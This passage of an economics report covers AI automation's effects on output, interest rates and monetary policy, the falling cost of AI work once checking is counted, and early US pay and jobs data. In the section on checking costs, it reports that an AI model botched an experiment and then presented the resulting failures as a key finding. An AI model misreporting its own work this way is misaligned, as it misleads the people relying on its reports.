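The optimists' case depends on somebody spending or investing the income that workers lose. Interest rates and taxes affect whether that happens, and central banks and governments can change them. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* questions Citrini Research's assumption that Washington would not respond aggressively to rising unemployment. Fornaro and Wolf build a model around this point.

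### How a smaller labour share shrinks output

The model has two groups, workers and owners. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners, who represent roughly the richest tenth of Americans, hold all the capital and enjoy both wealth itself and consumption. The richer they get, the more of each extra dollar they save. With the paper's parameter values and a fixed interest rate, 10 per cent more wealth raises an owner's consumption by less than 2 per cent.

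Machines do a share J of all tasks, and owners receive that share of output. Workers receive the other 1 − J. Leaving out the cost of changing the pace of investment,

output = (1 − J) × output + owners' consumption + investment

which rearranges to

output = (owners' consumption + investment) / J

Suppose J is 0.40 and owners spend 40 on consumption and investment together, so output is 100. If AI raises J to 0.44 and owners still spend 40, output falls to about 91. Workers' income drops from 60 to 51, while owners still receive 40. Owners would have to spend 44 to keep output at 100. If AI had also raised the economy's capacity to 110, they would have to spend 48.4 for all of it to be used.

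In the model, more capable machines encourage owners to invest more, but firms also expect lower sales, which discourages investment. If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, the two effects cancel exactly and investment doesn't change. This result depends on the model's simple production function. With a different one, investment might rise or fall somewhat.

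In Fornaro and Wolf's model, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's, no firm considers the sales that others lose when it automates. Fornaro and Wolf add that sales could fall even for the firms that automate, which they call a "paradox of productivity". The paradox appears only partly in their own numbers. Firms that newly automate sell about 21 per cent more units because their costs fall so much, and only the others sell fewer, but revenue falls by 7 per cent for both groups.

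### Why productivity can rise while jobs disappear

Employment depends on how much people buy compared with how much a full workforce could produce. Better technology raises how much the workforce could produce, so if spending stays the same or falls, firms need fewer people.

In the paper's simulation, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, closing half the remaining gap each year, and the economy's capacity eventually grows by 10 per cent. Fornaro and Wolf call these values highly speculative. The 10 per cent gain is ten times Daron Acemoglu's estimate of what AI will add to output in a decade. The table shows the long-run changes that the paper's equations imply under three policies.

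| Long-run change | Real interest rate stays fixed | Central bank keeps full employment | Central bank wants full employment but can't cut below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −7% | +10% | +2% |
| Employment | −13% | 0% | −6% |
| Output per worker | +7% | +10% | +9% |
| Workers' total income | −12% | +4.5% | −3% |
| Owners' income | 0% | +18% | +10% |

In the first column, each worker produces 7 per cent more, but 13 per cent fewer people have work. Real pay for those who keep their jobs ends about 1 per cent higher than it started. The whole loss comes from unemployment, so someone who looked only at wages would miss the slump.

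The first column is a benchmark for what happens without a policy response. No central bank is likely to hold its real rate steady for years while unemployment climbs that far.

Economists have long argued over whether productivity gains cut employment at first. Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, separated technology from other influences by assuming that only technology can permanently change output per hour. In most G7 economies, hours worked fell after technology improved, and the fall persisted. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2006), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, instead built a measure of US technology that corrects for how intensively firms use their staff and machines. When technology improved, hours and business investment fell sharply and output hardly changed. Several years later, hours and investment had recovered and output had risen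 strongly.

In *What Happens After a Technology Shock?*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003) challenged Galí's finding that hours worked fall after technology improves. Galí had analysed changes in hours, but they used the level of hours per person and found that hours rose. Fernald (2007) replied in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and Contractionary Technology Improvements* that slow swings in productivity growth and hours over several decades produce that result. Once he allowed for breaks in the productivity trend, hours fell again. Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan (2008) doubted the statistical method itself, because it can wrongly find a fall in hours in artificial data.

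The 2006 study doesn't use the disputed method, so it is stronger evidence for an initial fall in hours. It supports the idea that spending can lag behind capacity. It doesn't test the claim that automation lowers spending by moving income to owners, because its measure covers every kind of improvement, including those that don't change the labour share.

### A boom led by investment

If the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, output rises by only about 0.4 per cent in the first year, because firms have not yet built the equipment that the new methods require. They then invest heavily, which drives the early growth while consumption falls.

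Even in this boom, workers' consumption falls by about 2 per cent in the first year, because their share of output drops immediately and there is little extra output to share. It recovers as firms add capital and ends up 4.5 per cent higher, while owners' income rises four times as much.

Monetary policy can therefore restore jobs, but in this model it can't restore the workers' share of income, which falls from 60 to 57 per cent whatever the central bank does. The model also has only one kind of worker. Full employment means a displaced market analyst has a job somewhere at the going wage, which may be far below their old salary.

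### Why early automation can raise prices

Most people expect higher productivity to lower prices. In this model it raises them at first, and the reason is nominal wage rigidity.

When machines take over tasks, firms want less labour at the current wage. Employing everyone then requires a lower real wage. Since money wages hardly move, the real wage can fall only if prices rise. The model gives a simple relation for an economy at full employment:

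price level = money wage / (labour share × output per worker)

If the labour share falls by more than output per worker rises, prices go up. In the first year of the simulation, the labour share falls from 60 to 58.5 per cent, a drop of 2.5 per cent, while output per worker rises by only 0.4 per cent. Prices rise by about 2.2 per cent, in an economy that otherwise has no inflation. Later, as capital accumulates, output per worker catches up and inflation runs slightly below target.

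The central bank could hold prices constant instead of letting them rise, but it would have to keep interest rates high enough to push employment about 4 per cent below its full level in the first year. A bank that followed its inflation target would therefore cause a slump even if it made no technical mistake.

The effect is strongest for Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so technologies", which replace people without cutting costs much. A new model that can suddenly do an analyst's forecasting resembles this case. The effect can reverse if AI takes over no new tasks but capital becomes more productive in the tasks it already does. In the paper's equations, a 10 per cent rise in that productivity leaves the labour share unchanged, immediately raises output per worker by about 4 per cent, and lowers prices by almost as much if money wages don't change. Cheaper inference for work that AI already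 does resembles this second case.

The price effect also requires that wages don't fall and that the central bank insists on full employment. If pay for new hires in exposed occupations drops quickly, prices need to adjust less.

### When interest rates can't fall far enough

The natural interest rate follows a similar two-stage path, rising at first because firms want to borrow for new equipment. After the investment boom, spending by workers is a smaller part of the economy and owners save much of what they gain, so the rate has to fall below its starting point to keep demand up. In the simulation, the long-run return on capital drops from 5.5 to about 4.7 per cent.

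That is well above zero, but people accept a lower return on safe, easily sold bonds than on factories and data centres. Fornaro and Wolf set the difference at five percentage points. The natural rate on bonds then starts at only 0.5 per cent and falls to about −0.4 per cent. In the model, the central bank can't cut its interest rate below zero, so spending stays too weak and firms invest less. Output ends up only 2 per cent higher, as the last column of the table shows, although the technology could have raised it by 10 per cent.

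The trap in this simulation depends on the paper's simplifying assumption that the lower limit applies to the real interest rate. In practice, the limit applies to the nominal rate, at about zero, and most central banks aim for inflation of about 2 per cent. With inflation at 2 per cent, a real rate of −0.4 per cent needs a nominal rate of 1.6 per cent, which any central bank can set. The simulated fall in the natural rate would therefore not trap a central bank that people trusted to deliver its inflation target. A larger shift of income, a lower starting rate or falling inflation expectations could still trap it.

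The outcome also depends on whether AI raises output once or keeps raising its growth rate. The simulation assumes a single, gradual rise in automation. Fornaro and Wolf acknowledge that faster long-run growth could strengthen demand, because firms would keep investing and owners, expecting to be richer, would consume more. But if firms find it costly to speed up investment, the early boom is weaker and the natural rate may fall from the start.

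### Why subsidise jobs

Early on, the central bank pushes prices up if it supports employment. Later, it may be unable to support employment enough because it can only cut interest rates so far. Fornaro and Wolf favour an employment subsidy because it helps with both problems. The government pays part of every employer's wage bill and taxes owners to cover the cost. A cut in labour taxes would work the same way.

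In the example with J at 0.44, owners would receive 44 at an output of 100 but spend only 40, so output can't stay at 100. If the government taxes owners 4 and pays it to employers as a subsidy of about 6.7 per cent of wages, workers receive 60, while employers still pay only 56 after the subsidy. Owners have 40 left after tax and spend all of it, so output stays at 100.

The subsidy also lowers inflation, since it reduces employers' labour costs without cutting workers' take-home pay. In the first year of the simulation, a subsidy of about 2.2 per cent of wages would remove the whole rise in prices.

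Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax on automated tasks would discourage firms from replacing people. Fornaro and Wolf assume their subsidy is too small to make people cheaper than machines at any task machines can do, so it does not affect automation. It leads firms to use more labour only in the tasks people still perform.

The subsidy's effect on investment depends on its timing. When the economy is at full employment, the subsidy raises workers' spending, the central bank has to raise interest rates to offset it, and firms invest less. In a depressed economy, the extra spending encourages firms to invest more. A government that introduced the subsidy during the early boom would therefore reduce inflation but also slow the growth of capacity.

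Paying for the subsidy would be harder than in the model. There, owners pay a lump-sum tax, which they can't reduce by changing what they do. Real governments tax profits, dividends and capital gains, and owners might respond by investing less or moving money abroad. The subsidy in the example would also cost 4 per cent of output every year. Because it goes to all employers, most of the money would support jobs that AI doesn't threaten. It would keep total spending up but do little for the pay of market analysts.

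### Does AI justify lower interest rates?

Before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Kevin Warsh argued that the AI-driven rise in productivity gives the Fed room to cut interest rates without causing inflation, according to Axios. In his view, if firms can produce more at lower cost, faster growth need not push prices up, and high rates only hold growth back.

The economist Paul Krugman disputes this in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*. He concedes that AI could reduce production costs and, other things equal, inflation, but objects that nobody yet knows how large the gains will be. Smartphones changed daily life after 2007, yet productivity growth slowed. Much of the earlier productivity boom, from about 1995, came from mundane improvements such as better inventory management at Walmart. Meanwhile, data centres were already raising electricity prices,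 and memory chips had roughly tripled in price.

His more basic objection is that a real productivity boom would probably require higher interest rates. Firms that expect large returns want to borrow and invest more, and rates have to rise to keep total spending within what the economy can produce. Supporters of rate cuts often point to Alan Greenspan, who ran the Fed during the 1990s technology boom. Krugman replies that Greenspan made one emergency cut during a financial crisis but otherwise only refrained from raising rates while unemployment was very low.

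Krugman also accuses officials of adopting the AI argument because President Trump wanted lower rates. Their motives don't settle whether the argument is right.

Fornaro and Wolf agree with Krugman about the early years, when the investment boom raises the natural rate. But in their model the boom later ends, and workers' weaker spending lowers the rate. Lower interest rates would then be appropriate, but for a much less cheerful reason than Warsh's, because they would compensate for workers' lost income. If AI instead raises growth permanently, Krugman's argument also holds in the long run. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, made the same point in a speech that Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. Permanently faster productivity growth could increase firms' demand for funding and so raise interest rates, even if inflation falls.

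Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, explains why the effect on prices could go either way. In simplified form,

inflation = κ × output gap + λ × (input costs + market frictions − productivity) + β × expected inflation

The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output, and κ, λ and β measure how strongly each term affects prices. Warsh's argument concerns rising productivity, which lowers inflation. But AI can also make scarce inputs such as chips and specialist staff more expensive, and optimism about future profits can raise spending before any gains arrive. Productivity may even fall at first while firms reorganise.

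Lenzu stresses the danger of these occurring together. If reorganising is costly and investors have bid up AI shares, a country could face rising prices and a fragile financial system at once. Raising interest rates to control prices might make those shares fall, while cutting rates to protect the financial system could add to inflation. Lenzu recommends that central banks keep their existing goals but watch firms' costs and pricing directly, since AI makes it harder to tell a temporary boom from a lasting rise in capacity.

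### What the Federal Reserve faced in late 2026

Warsh took office in the spring of 2026, but the Fed did not cut rates. It voted unanimously to raise them in September (Barrett, 2026, *Fed minutes show most officials expected another rate hike before year's end*). In October it held its main rate at 3.75 to 4 per cent. Warsh told reporters that productivity growth was strong but inflation was too high (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*).

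AI was one reason for the inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September report that staff estimated consumer prices had risen by 3.8 per cent in the year to August. Staff attributed the increase in inflation mostly to tariffs, higher energy and input costs, and more expensive technology goods linked to the AI buildout. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* that by late October many officials thought demand from the buildout was straining supply, and that several saw price pressure spreading to other industries.

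Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, quotes Jefferson saying in November that the AI buildout was pushing up demand and inflation, and that any relief from productivity would come later. Jefferson didn't say when. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, likewise calls Warsh's view a long-run bet. Three days before Jefferson's remarks, Warsh gave a speech on AI that didn't mention inflation, though Rugaber notes that Warsh spent more time than before on the risks, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices.

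Central banks abroad also worried about inflation, but mainly because of energy. According to the Federal Reserve minutes, the European Central Bank raised its rate, citing the Middle East conflict.

Fornaro and Wolf warn of an unusual combination of fast productivity growth, high inflation and a weak labour market. The United States in late 2026 had the first two, but unemployment was low and had fallen. Real pay was falling, as in their model, but the model's mechanism depends on firms needing fewer workers, while the Fed's staff traced the inflation to tariffs, energy and equipment. AI wasn't clearly behind the fast productivity growth either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Fed economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only small effects on productivity and jobs so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity has causes that predate generative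 AI.

The model in Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (2026) fits these facts better. In it, firms must train staff and reorganise before they benefit from AI. Meanwhile, productivity dips and the firms' spending overheats the economy, so inflation rises first even when the technology replaces labour. Fighting that inflation does much less harm than in Fornaro and Wolf's model, because tight policy mostly curbs an excessive boom and barely slows adoption. Low unemployment suggests that the US economy in 2026 was closer to Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's case. A central bank that saw high inflation together with rising unemployment in exposed occupations would have more reason to worry about Fornaro and Wolf's.

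Interest rates may have little influence on the AI boom itself. Lichtenberg quotes Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, who thinks AI demand is largely beyond the Fed's reach. To offset that demand, the Fed would have to push the parts of the economy that do respond to rates, such as households with mortgages and small firms, close to recession. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes a shift of this kind, in which lower housing investment was, for the time being, offsetting the upward pressure on rates from data-centre investment.

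Loan records provide similar evidence. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan find that from early 2023, banks' investment lending commitments to firms in industries supplying the AI buildout grew about 6 per cent more than those to other borrowers at the same bank, although these firms' loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because strong demand for loans would raise both the amount and the rate.

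The AI boom is so large that its end would also test policymakers. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November that AI investment accounted for roughly 65 per cent of US growth over the previous three quarters, or somewhat less after subtracting imported equipment. If that investment collapsed, the Fed could cut rates by almost four percentage points before reaching zero. It would be free to do so if inflation fell along with spending on chips and power. If energy prices or tariffs kept inflation high, the Fed would have to choose between controlling inflation and protecting jobs, and Congress would have to provide more of the support.

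## What AI work costs once tokens, checking and scarce chips are counted

The spiral, the automation trap and the optimists' replies all assume that AI work keeps getting cheaper. Measured by the price of passing a fixed test, it is getting cheaper faster than any major technology before it. But employers pay for finished work, which that price doesn't measure.

### The price of passing the same test

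In 2025, the research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen over three years. It took scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, and tracked the price per token of models that could match them. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across tests and scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest falls had come in the latest year, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

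The price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI's newest update, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), instead tracks the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of compute.

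*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on it for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in price in under 18 months. The example is unusually favourable, because at the average pace the price would have fallen less than 50-fold.

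AI costs can fall more slowly on harder tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the "cost of pass", the expected spending needed to get one correct answer, including failed attempts. This cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only 3.2-fold a year on problems from a competition for strong school students.

A computer can instantly mark the answers to most of these tests, but a market report has no answer key. A falling price per exam question is therefore weak evidence of what it costs to produce a report that a client will accept.

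### Why firms' bills fall more slowly

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that suppliers' token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which are falls of 47 and 36 per cent a year. Roodman found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by 47 per cent a quarter. Both can be right because the models within each price tier keep improving. A firm that always buys the current mid-range model gets better work for somewhat less money, but could get the old quality of work for far less.

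Firms that always buy the best model may see prices rise. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol (Keenable, *GPT-6 Astra is elite at agents, math and cyber*). But in November 2026 Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, considerably less than its predecessor (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Gundlach and colleagues find that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

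Two opposing trends affect the number of tokens per task. Newer models can need far fewer for the same work. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports that one model used 43 million tokens on a set of university-level maths problems in April 2025, while another used 5 million in December and got the same score of about 27 per cent.

But firms are also giving models longer jobs. They increasingly use agents, models that work through many steps with software tools, reading files, running programs and reading the results. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that by August 2026 agents dominated inference traffic. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's staff, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than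 50 times as many.

Those figures count tokens per worker, so they reflect both longer tasks and more tasks. Longer tasks clearly played a part. Codex is OpenAI's agent software, and the share of its individual users who requested at least one job that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's staff are also an extreme case, since few employers make their own AI.

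Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, which suggest that the average price ordinary firms pay for a million tokens fell by three-quarters in a year. Part of the drop may come from the shift to agents, which reread the same material many times, because suppliers usually discount text they have already processed. If a firm's token price fell to a quarter while its use rose thirteenfold, its bill would more than triple, even if each task got cheaper.

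### A $2 calculation and a $2,400 day

AI can now do some expert work for very little money. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 for a total of $116, or about $2.33 per problem.

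An eight-hour day at the median market research analyst's wage costs $303, 130 times as much. A physicist's day would normally cost more.

The table compares the five agents in the study. The last column adds the cost of having an expert redo each problem the agent got wrong, at a hypothetical $600 a day. It assumes that someone can spot the wrong answers for free.

| Model | Tokens per problem | AI cost per problem | Correct out of 50 | Cost with failures redone |
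|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.7 million | $2.33 | 49 | $14 |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.2 million | $4.81 | 46 | $53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 12.1 million | $1.90 | 34 | $194 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.5 million | $0.75 | 27 | $277 |
| GLM 5.3 | 19.4 million | $6.23 | 21 | $354 |

DeepSeek's model used 27 times as many tokens as Astra but cost a third as much. Once the cost of having an expert redo the failures is included, it is about 19 times as expensive as Astra. A firm that chose its model by the price per token, or even by the AI bill per task, would therefore pick the more expensive one.

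The token counts also overstate the work involved, because about 90 per cent of Astra's tokens were input that the supplier had already processed. The 50 problems would have cost about $410 if all input had been charged at the full $10 per million tokens. Subscriptions can reduce the price further. Chandra and colleagues paid $180 for all their work with GLM, which would have cost $683 at list prices.

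These problems suited AI unusually well because they needed known techniques more than originality, and each had a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per problem in each setting, so the scores are somewhat uncertain. They also stress that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in a project, after choosing a question worth asking, and they don't think current agents choose questions well.

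Human experts make mistakes too. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found the errors were in the experts' solutions. Firms already review what their staff produce, so a fair comparison should count only the extra checking that AI work needs.

AI can be expensive when people use it all day. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 230 working days, that would come to $552,000. Median pay for computer and information research scientists in the United States was about $141,000 in 2024, according to the BLS, although OpenAI's researchers earn far more. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that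 the value of this use had recently been doubling about every month.

A day of AI support for one researcher thus costs about a thousand times as much as one physics calculation. Researchers can run several agents at once, for hours, on work that may lead nowhere. The $2,400 comes on top of the researcher's salary, so it doesn't show that AI has replaced anyone at that price. OpenAI pays for chips and electricity rather than list prices for its own models, and it gives up whatever customers would have paid for the same capacity.

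### What failed attempts and checking add

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked them by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in November and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, but that none of six models met the employee standard.

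Meeting 65 per cent of the requirements doesn't save 65 per cent of the work. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised the work on every October task if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and a reader who checked only the write-up could easily have believed it.

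However, AI is already practical for some tasks. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work.

A simple formula shows how much checking a firm can afford. Suppose a person checks every attempt, accepts the good ones and redoes the bad ones from scratch. Using AI then saves money if

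AI cost + checking cost < success rate × cost of doing the task by hand

OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The table applies the formula to a task that takes a person three hours, leaving out the cost of tokens.

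| Work | Success rate | Longest checking time at which AI still saves labour |
|---|---|---|
| All research tasks, March | 23% | 41 minutes |
| All research tasks, October | 46% | 83 minutes |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 142 minutes |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | 45 minutes |

The improvement in reliability between March and October gave the firm another 41 minutes for checking. If staff time costs $100 an hour and the AI bill for a task falls from $20 to $2 (all invented figures), the saving pays for only another 11 minutes of checking. For tasks of this length, reliability therefore matters much more than the price of tokens.

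Checking time depends on the work. A programmer can often run tests in a few minutes, but an analyst confirming the sources and assumptions behind a sales forecast may need most of the time it would take to write one. The formula overstates the cost of AI work when a failed attempt is still a useful draft, and understates it when checkers miss errors, because a client may then act on a false forecast.

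Faster models don't remove the cost of checking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer tasks such as filling in forms and updating records, taking roughly 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took roughly 75 minutes. A worker who does something else while waiting gains little from the roughly 35 minutes saved, and still has to find out whether the model succeeded.

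### When scarce compute protects jobs

Citadel Securities argued that rising demand would make compute too expensive for AI to take over some work. There are signs of a shortage. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which fits the jump in memory-chip prices that Krugman described.

Supply is also growing quickly. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Capacity grew faster because newer chips can improve at inference by much more than their raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But Epoch AI expects that pace to slow. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter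 has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much more slowly than in 2023.

Suppliers' prices are mixed evidence of a capacity shortage. OpenAI's higher price for Astra could reflect a shortage, a larger model or weak competition. Anthropic cut the price of its best public model in the same autumn, but it also limits how much subscribers can use and charges double for output that arrives 2.5 times as fast. Usage limits and fees for speed can ration capacity without raising the ordinary price, so a shortage may not show up in the price per token.

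Even a severe shortage would affect some work much more than other work. In the earlier example of a market report, AI used $20 of inference to save $420 of an analyst's time. Inference would have to become 21 times as expensive before the agency went back to doing everything by hand. A team of agents that uses $2,400 of inference to save $3,000 of labour would stop paying for itself if inference prices rose by 25 per cent. A shortage would therefore first protect people whose work takes AI a lot of compute for each dollar of their pay.

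Some buyers have already reached that point with the best models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. But a cheaper model may do those tasks well enough to compete with workers. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. That is nearly 20 times the number of white-collar workers in the United States. One agent isn't equivalent to one worker, but if the estimate is roughly right, a chip shortage won't protect workers whose tasks cheap models can do reliably.

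For other work, scarcity may only cause a delay. Suppose automating a group of jobs would take ten times the world's present capacity to run agents. If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, it would reach that level in 18 months. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, it would take 29 months. A hundredfold increase would take about three years at the faster rate and five at the slower. The wait would be longer if other users bought most of the new capacity, and shorter if models came to need less compute for the same work.

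Scarce compute could protect a job permanently only if other uses kept bidding up the price of compute at least as fast as models learned to do the job with less of it. A hard limit on electricity, land or chip production would make this more likely. But if the cost of a given level of performance kept falling 13-fold a year, a task that AI does today at ten times the cost of a person would cost less than a person within a year. Scarcity therefore gives more protection to work at the edge of what AI can do than to work that models already do well.

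### Which cost matters for which work

The costs of using AI do little to protect pay for short tasks whose results are easy to check. With AI, a basic chart or a standard calculation costs a few dollars at most, and the person who ordered it can often see whether it is right. The speed at which firms reorganise their work to use AI limits how fast these tasks are automated.

Checking and repairing AI output is the main cost of using AI for open-ended office work, such as designing a study, judging which findings matter or writing advice for a client. Cheaper tokens therefore barely lower the total cost, but a rise in reliability can lower it suddenly, as Epoch AI found with its charts.

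The cost of compute matters most for long projects that use many agents, such as AI research and large software jobs. As prices fall and new data centres open, firms can give more of this work to AI. These firms also compete with everyone else for chips, and because their work can be worth a great deal, they can outbid an employer that wants a top model to answer routine emails.

A market analyst's job includes tasks from the first two groups. The agency can hand over the competitor tables at once, but an experienced reader still has to check the sales forecasts. Unless the agency can tell in advance which forecasts are sound, it has to pay that reader to check all of them, including those the model got right.

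## What pay and employment data show so far

If AI already did a lot of office work cheaply and reliably, hiring or pay in occupations exposed to AI should have weakened. By late 2026, fairly good evidence from the United States suggested that fewer young people were getting jobs in those occupations, but it was uncertain how much of this was due to AI. There was less evidence on pay, and the studies partly contradicted each other.

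### Young workers in the payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known study, uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to September 2025, sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, and compares employment by age.

Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 per cent among workers aged 22 to 25 between late 2022 and September 2025, but rose by 6 to 9 per cent among older workers. Employment fell most among young software developers, by nearly 20 per cent from its peak.

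A gap like this could arise if firms that employ many programmers were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm in the same month. If high interest rates lead a firm to shrink all its teams equally, the cut does not affect this comparison. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs still fell relative to those in the least exposed ones. The abstract puts the relative fall at 16 per cent, while the main text gives 15 log points, or about 14 per cent. Older workers showed no significant gap.

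Employment of young people fell in occupations where people mostly delegate work to Claude, but grew in those where people mostly use it for help with their own work. This pattern is hard to explain with interest rates alone.

Pay hardly moved, and annual salaries followed similar trends regardless of workers' age or exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may be slow to change pay, or that AI may raise pay for as many workers as it hurts.

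The sample has some gaps. ADP's customers tend to grow faster than the typical American firm, and about 30 per cent of workers in its system have no recorded job title. The study also includes only firms that used ADP throughout the study period, so it misses start-ups, which may hire young people differently.

The three economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 冷眸 (2026), *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, describes the new results. On a simple descriptive measure, the employment gap between young workers in exposed jobs and those in less exposed ones widened from about 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Most of it came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Across workers of all ages, employment in more and less exposed occupations still followed broadly similar paths.

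In the revision, the economists are also more cautious about the cause. According to 冷眸, the gap shrinks after allowing for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI was widespread, and the gap in ADP's data is larger than in some national surveys. The estimates also became more sensitive to the choice of statistical model once the economists allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring. The last caveat matters because the comparison within firms had been the main argument against the interest-rate explanation.

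Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson as saying that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction".

### Lower pay in eleven occupations

The investment firm Apollo reached nearly the opposite conclusion about pay and jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used average pay by occupation from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a large government survey of employers. They matched 321 occupations to Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, and classed an occupation as highly exposed if people had used Claude for at least half its tasks, weighted by importance. They then compared how pay changed in highly exposed occupations and the rest between 2015–2022 and 2023–2025.

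Real pay in occupations highly exposed to AI grew 6.7 per cent less than in other occupations between the two periods, in total rather than per year. The researchers found no detectable effect on employment and concluded that firms were taking the gains from AI through lower wages instead of fewer staff.

Only eleven occupations passed the test for high exposure. The table gives Edlich and Slok's figures for each occupation's share of US workers and its changes in jobs and average real pay between 2022 and 2024.

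| Occupation | Share of tasks done with Claude | Share of workers | Jobs | Real pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | 0.24% | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | 1.73% | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | 0.14% | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Medical records specialists | 0.67 | 0.12% | +0.1% | +2.1% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 0.65 | 0.33% | +7.8% | +2.1% |
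| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | 0.03% | −11.5% | −1.5% |
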